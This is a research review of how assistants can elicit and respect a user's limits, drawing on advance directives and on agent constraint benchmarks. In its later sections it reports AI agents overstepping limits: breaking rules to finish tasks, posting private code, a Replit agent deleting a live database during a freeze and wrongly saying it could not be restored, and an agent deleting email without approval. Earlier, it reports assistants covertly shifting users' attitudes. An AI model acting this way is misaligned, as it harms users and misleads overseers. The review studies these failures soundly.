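In other experiments that Rahman and colleagues review, people who wrote with an assistant deliberately biased towards one side of a debate later reported attitudes closer to that side. Most did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warnings did not prevent the effect. In another of the reviewed experiments, a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five-minute chats, and the change lasted two weeks. Chats on unrelated matters had no effect.

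Developers therefore cannot rely on telling a model to be neutral. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) instructed its AI interviewer to offer people ideas if they needed inspiration "but try not to bias them". The models in Rahman and colleagues' study had stricter instructions than this and still swayed people. Less is known about praise and agreement, and *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists affirmation among the interviewer behaviours that need further research. Until there is better evidence, the assistant would do well to answer the shopkeeper's refusal of a loan with "I'll leave that out" instead of "That's very wise."

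These experiments measured general values and attitudes, and people's limits may be harder to change. If the same shift affected the shopkeeper, it would probably weaken the limit protecting her days with her father more than the one protecting her house, because she keeps those days for someone else's sake. The shift would also be strongest just after a long discussion, when an assistant might naturally ask her to confirm her limits. Recording them before the discussion keeps it from influencing her answers.

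### Reminding or persuading

An assistant that suggested nothing would miss much of what matters to the user. In three studies by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), reported in *Generating Objectives*, people listing their aims for an important decision consistently left out nearly half of the aims that mattered to them. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, found that stories and pictures helped people express a wider range of environmental values. Health researchers call this kind of help values clarification, which *Clarifying Values* defines as sorting out what matters to a person in a given health decision.

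A person may accept a suggested aim because she already held it, or only because someone has just suggested it. Researchers could separate the two by giving people opposite suggestions. Suppose they divide 300 people who plan to open a business into three equal groups. The assistant tells the first group that some people never borrow from relatives. It tells the second that some people would much rather borrow from relatives than from a bank, and it doesn't mention relatives to the third. It then asks everyone which loans they would refuse.

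Both suggestions bring relatives to mind, but they point in opposite directions. Suppose each group has 100 people. If 40 in the first group and 38 in the second refuse such loans, compared with 10 in the third, the assistant has mainly reminded people of a limit they already had. If the numbers are 40, 12 and 10, the direction of the suggestion accounts for 28 refusals per 100 people. An assistant should not store answers like these as hard constraints without checking them further.

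With a single user, the assistant has only weaker checks. It can ask her to describe a time when the limit mattered and see whether she explains it in her own terms. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study reused words and ideas from their own conversation with the model, so an explanation that repeats the assistant's phrases is poor evidence. The assistant can also suggest a limit she is unlikely to hold. If she accepts it too, she may be agreeing with everything the assistant suggests.

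Some changes of mind are sound. Suppose the assistant tells the shopkeeper that a personal guarantee would let the lender pursue her savings, and she then rules guarantees out. Because the information is true and she can check it, the new limit is as much hers as any she had before.

### How well the remedies work

Asking in two formats has the best support, because the experiments on choosing and pricing show how easily a single format can mislead. If the shopkeeper refuses plan A and also says that no gain would make up for its risk, the limit doesn't depend on the type of question. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, tried something similar with members of the West German public, who expressed their values on energy policy both informally and through a formal procedure. The two sets conflicted, and the participants resolved the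 conflicts themselves. Ordinary people can evidently resolve such conflicts, but there were only two meetings, so the study can't show that the resolved values would last.

Asking for counterexamples also changes some answers. But Baron and Leshner asked only for reasons to relax a refusal, so their experiments don't show that the new answers are better.

The evidence for a delay is indirect. The shift Rahman and colleagues measured faded within one further task, so even a short break might remove an accidental influence. It would do little against deliberate persuasion that lasts for two weeks. A break could also make the user miss an offer that is about to expire, and in that case the system should rely on the limits it recorded earlier.

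Restating an answer catches misunderstandings. *A new method for valuing health* criticises standard health surveys partly because interviewers typically don't reflect people's answers back to them. VeriPlan's users also valued seeing its version of their rules, but none of this shows that restatement makes the underlying value more stable. The restatement should not add an interpretation. If a shopkeeper says she will not give a lender a claim on her house, the assistant should repeat that rule rather than tell her she is nervous about debt.

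Recording confidence has the weakest evidence of the five. Fischhoff's 1997 project aimed partly to describe how definite people's answers are, so that officials would not treat tentative answers as firm. Recording confidence can serve that purpose even if it doesn't improve the answers. If the shopkeeper is certain about the house and unsure about 0.5 per cent, the record shows which part to raise again. The system should keep applying both in the meantime, because people can be unsure of the exact figure and still be right that the risk must be small.

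### Is probing a form of pressure?

All of these remedies except a delay involve asking again, and a person may take a second question as a hint that her first answer was wrong. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a similar worry about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create the preferences he then claims to respect. According to Slovic, MacLean concluded that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offered no simple rules for it.

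Repeated probing can lead people to drop a refusal without giving them any new information. If every round removed one refusal in ten, as Baron and Leshner's first experiment did, five rounds would remove about 41 per cent of refusals. An assistant that kept asking until the answer changed would find nearly every limit negotiable, and a bank's assistant would have a financial reason to keep asking.

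Accepting the first answer doesn't avoid influence, though, because the wording and order of the first question may have influenced it too. If the shopkeeper said "no loans" only because the system had just described a bankruptcy, accepting her answer would preserve the effect of that description. Asking again in a different form gives her a chance to correct her answer.

Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* distinguishes trades that people find difficult, where help with the decision may be welcome, from trades that are truly taboo, where others must respect the refusal. The system can't identify the kind of trade in advance, so it needs the user's permission to ask. It might say, "I'll leave out every plan that uses your house. May I ask one question to check that I've understood?" If the user says no, the limit stands as stated. If the user agrees, the question should be as likely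 to tighten the limit as to loosen it, and the user should not have to justify keeping it.

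## Whether an earlier limit should bind later

Suppose the shopkeeper keeps her limit each time she is asked to review it, but three years later she asks her assistant to find the best loan secured on her house. She may have changed her mind after long thought, or she may be frightened of losing the shop. The assistant has to decide how much weight to give the earlier limit.

Medicine has the longest record of such conflicts. In an advance directive, a person states what others may or may not do to her if she later cannot decide. One form is the living will, which lists treatments to give or withhold in named conditions, such as "no breathing machine if I am permanently unconscious". In a durable power of attorney for health care, she instead appoints a proxy, often a spouse or child, to decide for her. People with severe mental illness can write a psychiatric advance directive for their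 next crisis, listing the treatments they prefer and the early signs of a relapse. They usually recover after the crisis and can then revise the directive.

American law has required hospitals since 1990 to tell patients about advance directives. But *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) points out that many people never write one, and that no directive is detailed enough to give clear instructions for every situation.

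### What living wills achieved

In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) concluded that living wills failed at every step required for them to work. People must write one, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach the person making the decision, who must understand and follow it.

About 18 per cent of Americans had a living will. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one. When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, they usually said only that they did not want to be a vegetable. Researchers who checked the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills found the form itself in only 16 per cent of the charts. Relatives correctly predicted a patient's choice about 70 per cent of the time, and those who had read the living will did no better.

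Emergency doctors who had never met the patient, however, predicted the patient's wishes better with the living will than without it. An assistant that knows little about the shopkeeper is in a similar position, so a written limit may help it more than the living will helped the relatives. The assistant can also keep the limit at hand, which solves the problem of the missing form.

Vague conditions are harder to fix. Joan Teno and her colleagues, whose work Fagerlin and Schneider describe, found that doctors and families did not apply a directive until they saw the patient as hopelessly ill, and by then treatment looked pointless anyway. A shopkeeper who writes "I will close if the business is failing" makes the same mistake, because she can always hope for a better month. She and the assistant could check a condition such as "I will close if I miss two rent payments."

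Fagerlin and Schneider oppose a policy of urging everyone to sign a living will. They would still consider one for a patient whose crisis is near and whose wishes are strong and specific. The shopkeeper's rule about a loan she can already foresee fits that description better than most living wills do.

### How long the answers last

The evidence on whether end-of-life preferences are stable seems to conflict. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally steadier than requests for it, which gives some support to asking people what they would refuse. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711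 patients, and in ten of them at least half the patients changed their wishes.

Much of the difference may come from how researchers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and the studies asked between two and seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. If each person had a 10 per cent chance of changing her answer each time she was asked again, a study with two rounds would find 10 per cent unstable, and one with seven rounds would find 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, even though people in both were equally likely to change their answers each time.

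Some of those changes probably come from careless answers, and others are temporary. Fagerlin and Schneider report a study in which patients wanted life-sustaining treatment less after a stay in hospital, then returned almost to their earlier view within three to six months. In another study, 18 women in a natural-childbirth class mostly wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Their preference shifted towards avoiding pain once labour was under way, then back towards avoiding anaesthesia for the next birth.

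Changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness accounted for many of the shifts that Murali and colleagues found. Advance planning did not clearly prevent them, although Auriemma and colleagues had found that people who had planned had steadier wishes. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) reports that in nearly all the studies it reviewed, people rated preferences that the researchers had chosen. Limits that people name themselves might last longer, but those studies can't show whether they do.

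### Worse than death

Some patients say they would rather die than live in certain conditions. Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to rate conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Rubin says many rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine, being confined to bed and constant confusion as no better than death (*What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania).

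He also warns against taking the ratings literally. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated. Someone asked only about incontinence may imagine incontinence alone, or may picture a general decline that the question did not mention. People also adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss* likewise argues that calling a condition worse than death doesn't necessarily mean wanting doctors to let patients in that condition die.

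How people judge a state of health can depend heavily on the circumstances they imagine. In *Does context matter?* (2025), people in three countries compared states of health described on a standard questionnaire. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the share of states that came out as worse than death rose from 12.2 to 24.6 per cent in the United Kingdom, from 15.5 to 32.5 per cent in Australia, and from 5.3 to 14.7 per cent in Ireland.

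Losing a house is easier to picture than having dementia, but the shopkeeper could still be wrong about what it would be like. If she imagines living on the street when she would actually move to a rented flat nearby, her limit rests partly on a mistake. The assistant can ask what she thinks would happen if she lost the house.

### Trials in which planning helped

The best results come from psychiatry. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalised against their will in the past year. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a trained worker who had experienced mental illness. Over the next 12 months, 27.0 per cent of this group had a compulsory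 admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the group receiving usual care. An earlier meta-analysis of five trials found that advance statements of this kind cut the risk by about a quarter.

The directives alone can't easily explain the whole effect. At the control group's rate, about 78 of the 196 people offered help would have had a compulsory admission, and 53 did, which is 25 fewer. But only 29 people used their directive in a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 of those cases. Talking to a peer worker and planning for a relapse may have helped people who never needed the directive. The share of people admitted for any reason hardly differed (35.7 and 39.9 per cent), so some people may have agreed to an admission that would otherwise have been compulsory. Everyone knew which group they were in, which could also have influenced the decisions.

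*Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a randomized trial, measured decisional conflict, which is how torn and uncertain people feel about a choice. Patients who had planned scored 13.47, compared with 36.28 for the control group, and the gap was still large six months later. But 20 patients in the planning group had no score at discharge, compared with seven in the control group, and those who dropped out may have felt worse.

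In 2021, the palliative care doctors Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that decades of research had not shown that planning makes later care match patients' earlier wishes. They preferred to prepare patients and families to decide when the choice arises. Defenders of planning replied that this test was too narrow, because planning can also make patients more confident and spare their families distress.

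Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. The shopkeeper might benefit from talking through her limits even if she later changes half of them, but that benefit would not justify an assistant enforcing the old list.

### The contented patient

Even when an earlier wish was clear and the document reached the right people, whether it should prevail over what the person seems to want now is a moral question. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, read mysteries although her place in the book jumped around, and struck the student as remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now catches pneumonia, her doctors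 must decide whether to give her antibiotics.

Dworkin's argument for following the paper has four premises.

1. People care about more than how their lives feel. Margo's pleasure in a sandwich is an experiential interest. Her wish to have lived independently, or to be remembered in a certain way, is a critical interest, because it concerns what makes her life a good one in her own judgement.
2. A critical interest can survive after the person has stopped thinking about it, just as we can wrong someone by breaking a promise she has forgotten.
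3. The right to decide for oneself protects the ability to shape a life according to one's own values. Margo has lost this ability, so what she wants now lacks the authority of what she decided earlier.
4. She is still the person who signed.

It follows that treating her would violate her autonomy, though Dworkin allows that there might be other good reasons to treat her.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She disputes the first premise because she doubts that most people have a settled picture of how their whole life should go, since many live one day at a time. She disputes the third by arguing that a healthy person choosing for a future with dementia knows too little about it for the choice to deserve the respect we give an informed patient's choice. She also questions the fourth. If Margo's memory and character have changed enough, it is unclear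 why the woman who signed should have power over the woman who now enjoys her days. Dresser wants doctors to give more weight to the patient in front of them.

Part of this disagreement depends on why Margo refused treatment. If she refused because she expected dementia to make her miserable, she was wrong, and that reason no longer holds. If she refused because she did not want her children to remember her with dementia, her happiness is irrelevant. Dworkin's case is hardest to answer in this second situation, because no new fact about how dementia feels would change her reason for refusing.

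A person can settle this in advance if someone asks, "If you turned out to be content, would you still want us to follow this?" Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer. Of these patients, 39 per cent chose "no leeway", 31 per cent chose "complete leeway", and the rest fell in between, so no single rule about overriding directives could have suited all of them.

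People also seem to remain willing to grant leeway after reflection. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* reports a study that asked people whether a relative could depart from their stated wishes about taking part in medical research. A month after a group deliberation session, 71 per cent would allow this even for a risky gene-transfer study.

The shopkeeper may face a problem like Margo's with her father. Suppose he once made her promise never to put him in a home. His memory has since failed. He recently spent two weeks in a home while she was ill, and now he asks when he can go back to the singing there. If he asked for the promise because he feared being lonely, she can reasonably let him return. If he asked because he believed that children should look after their parents, the promise is harder to set aside, though she may still think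 that his present happiness matters more.

Her own case is different because she can still decide. Dworkin's third premise then favours her present wish, since she is as able to judge when she asks about the loan as she was when she set the limit. The limit could override her later decision only if she had asked for that in advance, not merely because it came first.

### Tying oneself to the mast

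In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists use the term self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, for a similar instruction, in which a person consents in advance to compulsory treatment in a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study with patients, professionals and researchers in Germany, the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

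Many people who might need such a contract like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed comments from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, and most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Among the 65 opponents, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid, and 26 objected on grounds such as human rights. The true level of support could be much lower, because only about 6 per cent of the people the survey reached completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

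The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few patients have completed one and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

The main worry about a Ulysses contract is that it may bind someone who can still decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a model that avoids this, in which doctors can enforce an advance directive only if they find that the patient has lost the ability to decide about treatment. The directive describes how her thinking changes when she is ill, which helps doctors assess her capacity.

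Another defence of self-binding is that the person approves of it both before and after the crisis. This is persuasive in mania because the person's judgement has failed in between, which a doctor can try to establish. But many of the women in the childbirth study also preferred to avoid pain relief both before and after labour, and few people would want a midwife to refuse it because of what the mother preferred last month. She understands what she is asking for, and she is the one in pain.

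A bank's offer that expires at midnight tempts the shopkeeper, but she can still use her judgement. She could reasonably ask her assistant to slow her down, but the assistant would need a much stronger justification to refuse outright.

### Language models and final wishes

Researchers have begun to use language models to help people form and record these wishes. *PreCare* (2025) describes AI assistants meant to help people explore their values, understand the medical facts and feel more confident in their decisions. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) looks at using AI for such conversations in the emergency department.

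A model could also act as a proxy. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an agent on their views and considered five scenarios about resuscitation. They agreed with the agent in 86.7 per cent of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 70 per cent that relatives achieve, because relatives had to predict an answer they had not seen, while the participants judged the agent's recommendation along with its reasoning. That reasoning often reassured them even when the agent recommended something else. Disagreements tended to be over relationships, feelings or money. The way a scenario was set up influenced 76 per cent of their decisions, so an agent that copied one answer perfectly might still be wrong in slightly different circumstances.

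A model with little information about someone may rely on patterns learned from data about people like her. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found bias across ethnicity, age and diagnosis in a substantial share of GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to expose it, including questions about advance care planning. Training a model on relatives' past decisions could add another error. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (2025), which used ChatGPT-4o to analyse people's reasons, reports that surrogates were less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment for people with dementia. A model trained on those choices would learn what relatives decide, which may not be what the patients wanted.

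*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a way to check whether a stated wish has any effect. The researchers gave four models the same clinical cases with no patient statement and with 12 different ones, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. Each model had to make a recommendation and report whether the patient's values had influenced it. Comparing the recommendations across these versions shows whether that report is true.

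### Rules for changing a limit

The shopkeeper may lift her own limits as long as she is able to decide for herself. The assistant may not lift them because it predicts she would agree, since the studies give no reason to trust such a prediction when the harm is serious. If a limit records a promise, the person she promised must also consent to lifting it, so her brother has to agree before she drops her days with her father.

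She should name someone to decide when she can't, and say how much leeway that person has. If she had given her brother the power to approve urgent bills, he could have paid the insurance premium that fell due while she was in hospital. Fagerlin and Schneider prefer proxies to living wills for this reason, because a proxy knows the facts at the time. But proxies make mistakes too. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* cites a hospice study of 92 pairs in which patient and relative typically agreed on 14 of 30 items. The brother should therefore have power over insurance premiums but perhaps not over the house.

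**Whether to wait.** A delay protects her if her request comes from a passing mood, and costs her something if she means it. Let *c* be the chance that she means it and *f* the chance that a passing mood would end during the delay. Let *H* be the loss if she acts on a passing mood, and *D* the cost of making her wait when she has really changed her mind. A delay is worth having when

(1 − *c*) × *f* × *H* > *c* × *D*

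Suppose she asks for plan A, the loan secured on the house. With the £10 million penalty for losing the house from an earlier example, plan A is worth £150,000 less to her than plan B, so *H* is £150,000. If *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.8, the left side is £12,000. A week's delay that costs her £300 in trade makes the right side £270, so she should wait.

The result changes if the bank's offer will expire. Suppose she now values the house at its market price of £300,000. Plan A is then worth about £34,000 more to her than plan B, and she would lose all of that by waiting. The right side rises to about £31,000, so the delay is no longer justified. With these figures, she should wait only if the chance that she means it is below about 78 per cent. But a late-night deadline is a reason to think she is less likely than usual to mean it.

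The calculation uses her old value for one mistake and her new value for the other, because each is a mistake only if she will stand by the value used for it. The assistant can't measure *c* accurately either, so when she first sets the limit, it should ask whether she wants a delay before she can drop it, how long the delay should be, and whether a deadline may shorten it. If she asked for no delay, the assistant can suggest one but should not impose it.

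Adding a limit can stay easier than dropping one, as it was when she first looked at plans, unless the new limit itself causes something she cannot undo. If she says in a bad week, "Spend nothing more on the shop," following that instruction could mean that the insurance lapses or she breaks the lease. The assistant should therefore check a stricter limit as carefully as a looser one when obeying it would close off a choice.

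Regularly asking a user whether a limit still holds can weaken it, just as repeated probing can. If she has a 5 per cent chance of carelessly dropping the limit at each check, monthly checks over five years give her a 95 per cent chance of dropping it at least once. Requiring her to give the same answer twice, a week apart, cuts this to about 14 per cent if the two mistakes are independent.

It makes more sense to ask when something relevant has changed, such as her father's death, a marriage or a large change in income. The hospital study suggests that the weeks after such an event are a poor time for a final answer. The assistant can note what she says then and confirm it some months later, or sooner if she is about to sign something.

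People often don't notice that their views have changed, so the assistant should ask the user for her limit again before showing her the old answer. If the two answers differ, she can explain why. "Dad has died, and I don't need the house to be here for him" is a good reason to lift the limit, but if she says "I suppose I was being silly", the assistant should ask another question.

Suppose the shopkeeper asks to be bound. She has bipolar disorder and once tried to remortgage during a manic episode, so she tells her assistant, "If I've hardly slept for three nights and I ask to borrow against the house, don't help me. Ring my brother." The assistant can follow this rule because she chose it and the assistant can ask her how much she has slept. It cannot judge whether she has lost the ability to decide, so her brother, and if necessary a doctor, has to take over.

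Refusing to help with a loan application is far milder than compulsory treatment, and she can still go to the bank herself. A wrong refusal therefore does less harm, but the rule also protects her less than the ropes protected Odysseus. The rule should lapse after a year unless she renews it while well. Her limit against pledging the house would remain after that, but she could again lift it herself.

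## Whether AI systems keep to the limits they are given

Suppose the shopkeeper has stated her limit clearly: "I will not sign anything that gives a lender a claim on my house." To protect her, the system has to interpret the sentence correctly, remember it an hour later, recognise such a claim when a contract words it differently, and keep to the limit even when the most profitable plan would break it. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly in separate experiments and rarely with limits as serious as hers.

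### From a sentence to a formula

Lee and colleagues tested how well U-Define, the planning system that sorts rules into hard and soft, translated hard rules into logic. They randomly selected 36 rules that participants had written and compared the system's formulas with ones the first author had written and a senior author had checked. On average, the two versions were 83.12 per cent similar.

The measure compares spelling, so the result doesn't mean that the system translated five rules in six correctly. It counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other. If the system wrote "G pledge" (always pledge) instead of "G !pledge" (never pledge), the two would differ by one character in nine and score about 89 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrote "pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces" where the researchers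 had "pack_long_sleeve_shirts". Those names are only 46 per cent similar, but a reader would take them to mean the same thing.

Unlike a reader, a model checker needs the names in the rule and the plan to match. Wrong names were the most common fault, with 13 instances. If the shopkeeper's rule forbids "pledge_house" but the translated plan calls the same step "sign_secured_loan", the checker would report no breach. A wrong name in a prohibition tends to hide a breach in this way, while a wrong name in a requirement tends to cause a false alarm.

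Four translations left out a logical connection. For example, one turned a rule that the cook must get a snack during the cooking into a rule that the cook must get one at some point. The system made no mistakes with words such as "always" and "until". Lee and colleagues estimate that similarity would rise to 94.32 per cent if a later version corrected the mismatched names. The translator was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 converted the plans. Current models would probably do better, but this test can't show by how much.

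Half of the 12 everyday users became more frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called a single missed rule a "deal breaker". This reaction is reasonable because people label a rule as hard so they can stop checking it themselves. After one unreported breach, they have to check every rule again.

### Advice that avoids the obstacle

A system can also have all the facts and still fail to address them in its reply. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study what they call goal displacement, where a reply offers reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. They wrote 230 requests for advice on matters such as health, money and parenting, and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the requests, a fact such as a cutoff that excluded the user from a scheme made the obvious answer wrong. In half of those, the user was also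 distressed.

The raters ignored every sentence that only offered support and judged whether the rest was a proper answer. In one example, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply can be kind, but it also tells the user to file for unemployment benefit today and work out monthly spending. A reply that mostly says to take time and lean on friends has almost nothing left once the supportive sentences are ignored.

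Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, never failed in this way across the 130 requests, while Llama 3 8B failed 37.7 per cent of the time. Newer models often did much better than older ones from the same company. For example, GPT-4o-mini failed in 32.3 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 2.3 per cent. Failures were rare on legal and financial questions (2.8 and 3.8 per cent) and more common on questions about relationships (14.1 per cent).

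A score of zero does not show that the replies kept to the user's limits, because the main figure counts only replies in which support crowded out substance. A detailed guide to getting a loan secured on the house would pass the deletion test even if the shopkeeper had ruled out such loans. The raters scored separately whether a reply acknowledged the constraint, and Ariel and Laban warn that the benchmark does not establish whether the advice is correct or safe. The benchmark also covers only the first reply, and its constraints are facts about the user's situation, not things the user refuses to accept.

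### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model may follow a limit at first and break it later in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a computer fault to investigate and eight rules about how to write. Three of the rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

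Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time. It obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of runs when tested at the fifth turn, but in only 33 per cent at the sixteenth. Of the four models for which Gamage had rule-by-rule results, three broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept almost all its rules throughout.

The amount of text in a conversation seems to affect compliance more than the number of turns does. Gamage added descriptions of software tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to some conversations, and models broke more rules as the text grew. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already fallen too far.

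A model may well keep to a ban on pledging someone's house for longer than it keeps to a trivial ban on bullet points. But most of the limits in this report are prohibitions too. An assistant could follow an instruction to end every message with "I have checked your limits" and still recommend a forbidden loan in the same message. It would be safer to make the assistant quote the relevant clause beside each limit before it recommends anything, because that turns the prohibition into a task. Gamage did not test this.

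### The same limit in other words

The shopkeeper's rule mentions lenders, but a supplier's credit agreement might also let the supplier register a charge over her property. The system has to recognise that this is the same harm. Some reasons to stop are visible in the user's request, while others, like the clause in the supplier's agreement, appear only once the agent is at work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into the 263 pairs of test tasks in *AgentAbstain*.

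*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models would change their decisions when one important detail changed. In one pair of cases, an agent asked to clean up generated files proposes either to move a picture to the Trash or to delete it permanently. Each of the 48 pairs was meant to change only one of four details: whether the user had asked for the action, how much was at stake, whether the action could be undone, or who would see it. The models changed their decisions in the expected direction in 46 to 71 per cent of the pairs. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, although some of these pairs changed other details too.

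Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and phrases. It agreed with three human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Such a system would stop at the word "mortgage" but miss the clause in the supplier's agreement. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise the shopkeeper's limit in an unfamiliar contract.

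The models were also more careful when judging a proposed action than when doing the task themselves. All ten asked less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, chose to ask permission in 47.5 per cent of judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

When a written rule settled what to do, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it with accuracy between 97.3 and 100 per cent. Their only errors were six unnecessary questions. The cases were short and artificial, and the models had no unfinished task that conflicted with the rule.

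### When the rule blocks the task

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes that conflict in every task. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models office jobs that they could not finish without breaking a rule. For example, an agent might have to send a batch of payments when one lacks a required signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the agent could follow the rule only by leaving the job unfinished and reporting back. In some runs, the researchers told the agent to see the job through and sent it back to work whenever it stopped early.

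| Where the agent found the rule | Runs that broke it | Runs that broke it when told to persist |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. Under pressure to persist, 98.3 per cent of the breaches of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of 98 breaches that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. Breach rates varied widely between models. Under the same pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent.

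An assistant that saves a user's limits in a profile and looks them up later may obey them less reliably, as agents in the experiment did with rules in documents. This is a guess, because those documents contained an organisation's rules, not the user's own. But copying the shopkeeper's limits into the instructions for every new task takes little effort.

Pressure to perform has a similar effect on other kinds of rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where performance targets conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Violation rates ranged from zero to 62.8 per cent, and most were at least 25 per cent.

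Users also expect an agent to respect limits that they never spell out. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult an online forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's private code there under the user's name.

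Across 6,864 runs with four recent models, agents overstepped their limits in 19.2 per cent. Giving them more time to reason made almost no difference overall (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 at high). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Asking may have prevented some breaches, but the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask, so those that did may have been more careful in other ways too.

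### Two breaches outside the laboratory

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live databases from those used for development.

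In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to delete, but not to act until she approved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model control of a user's computer. It had waited for her approval on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the software had to shorten the conversation to fit the model's memory. By her account, the shortened conversation left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

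Most of what is known about both cases comes from the users' own accounts, and two cases can't show how often this happens. They do show that clear wording is not enough, since Lemkin and Yue had each given an explicit instruction of the kind that models follow almost perfectly in short tests. Yue had first tried hers on an inbox too small to cause the problem.

### What developers say their models should do

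OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model working on its own should stay within a scope agreed with the people it works for, including which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The model should also ask for confirmation before steps that could have serious consequences. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that its Claude models should take special care with destructive actions and that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

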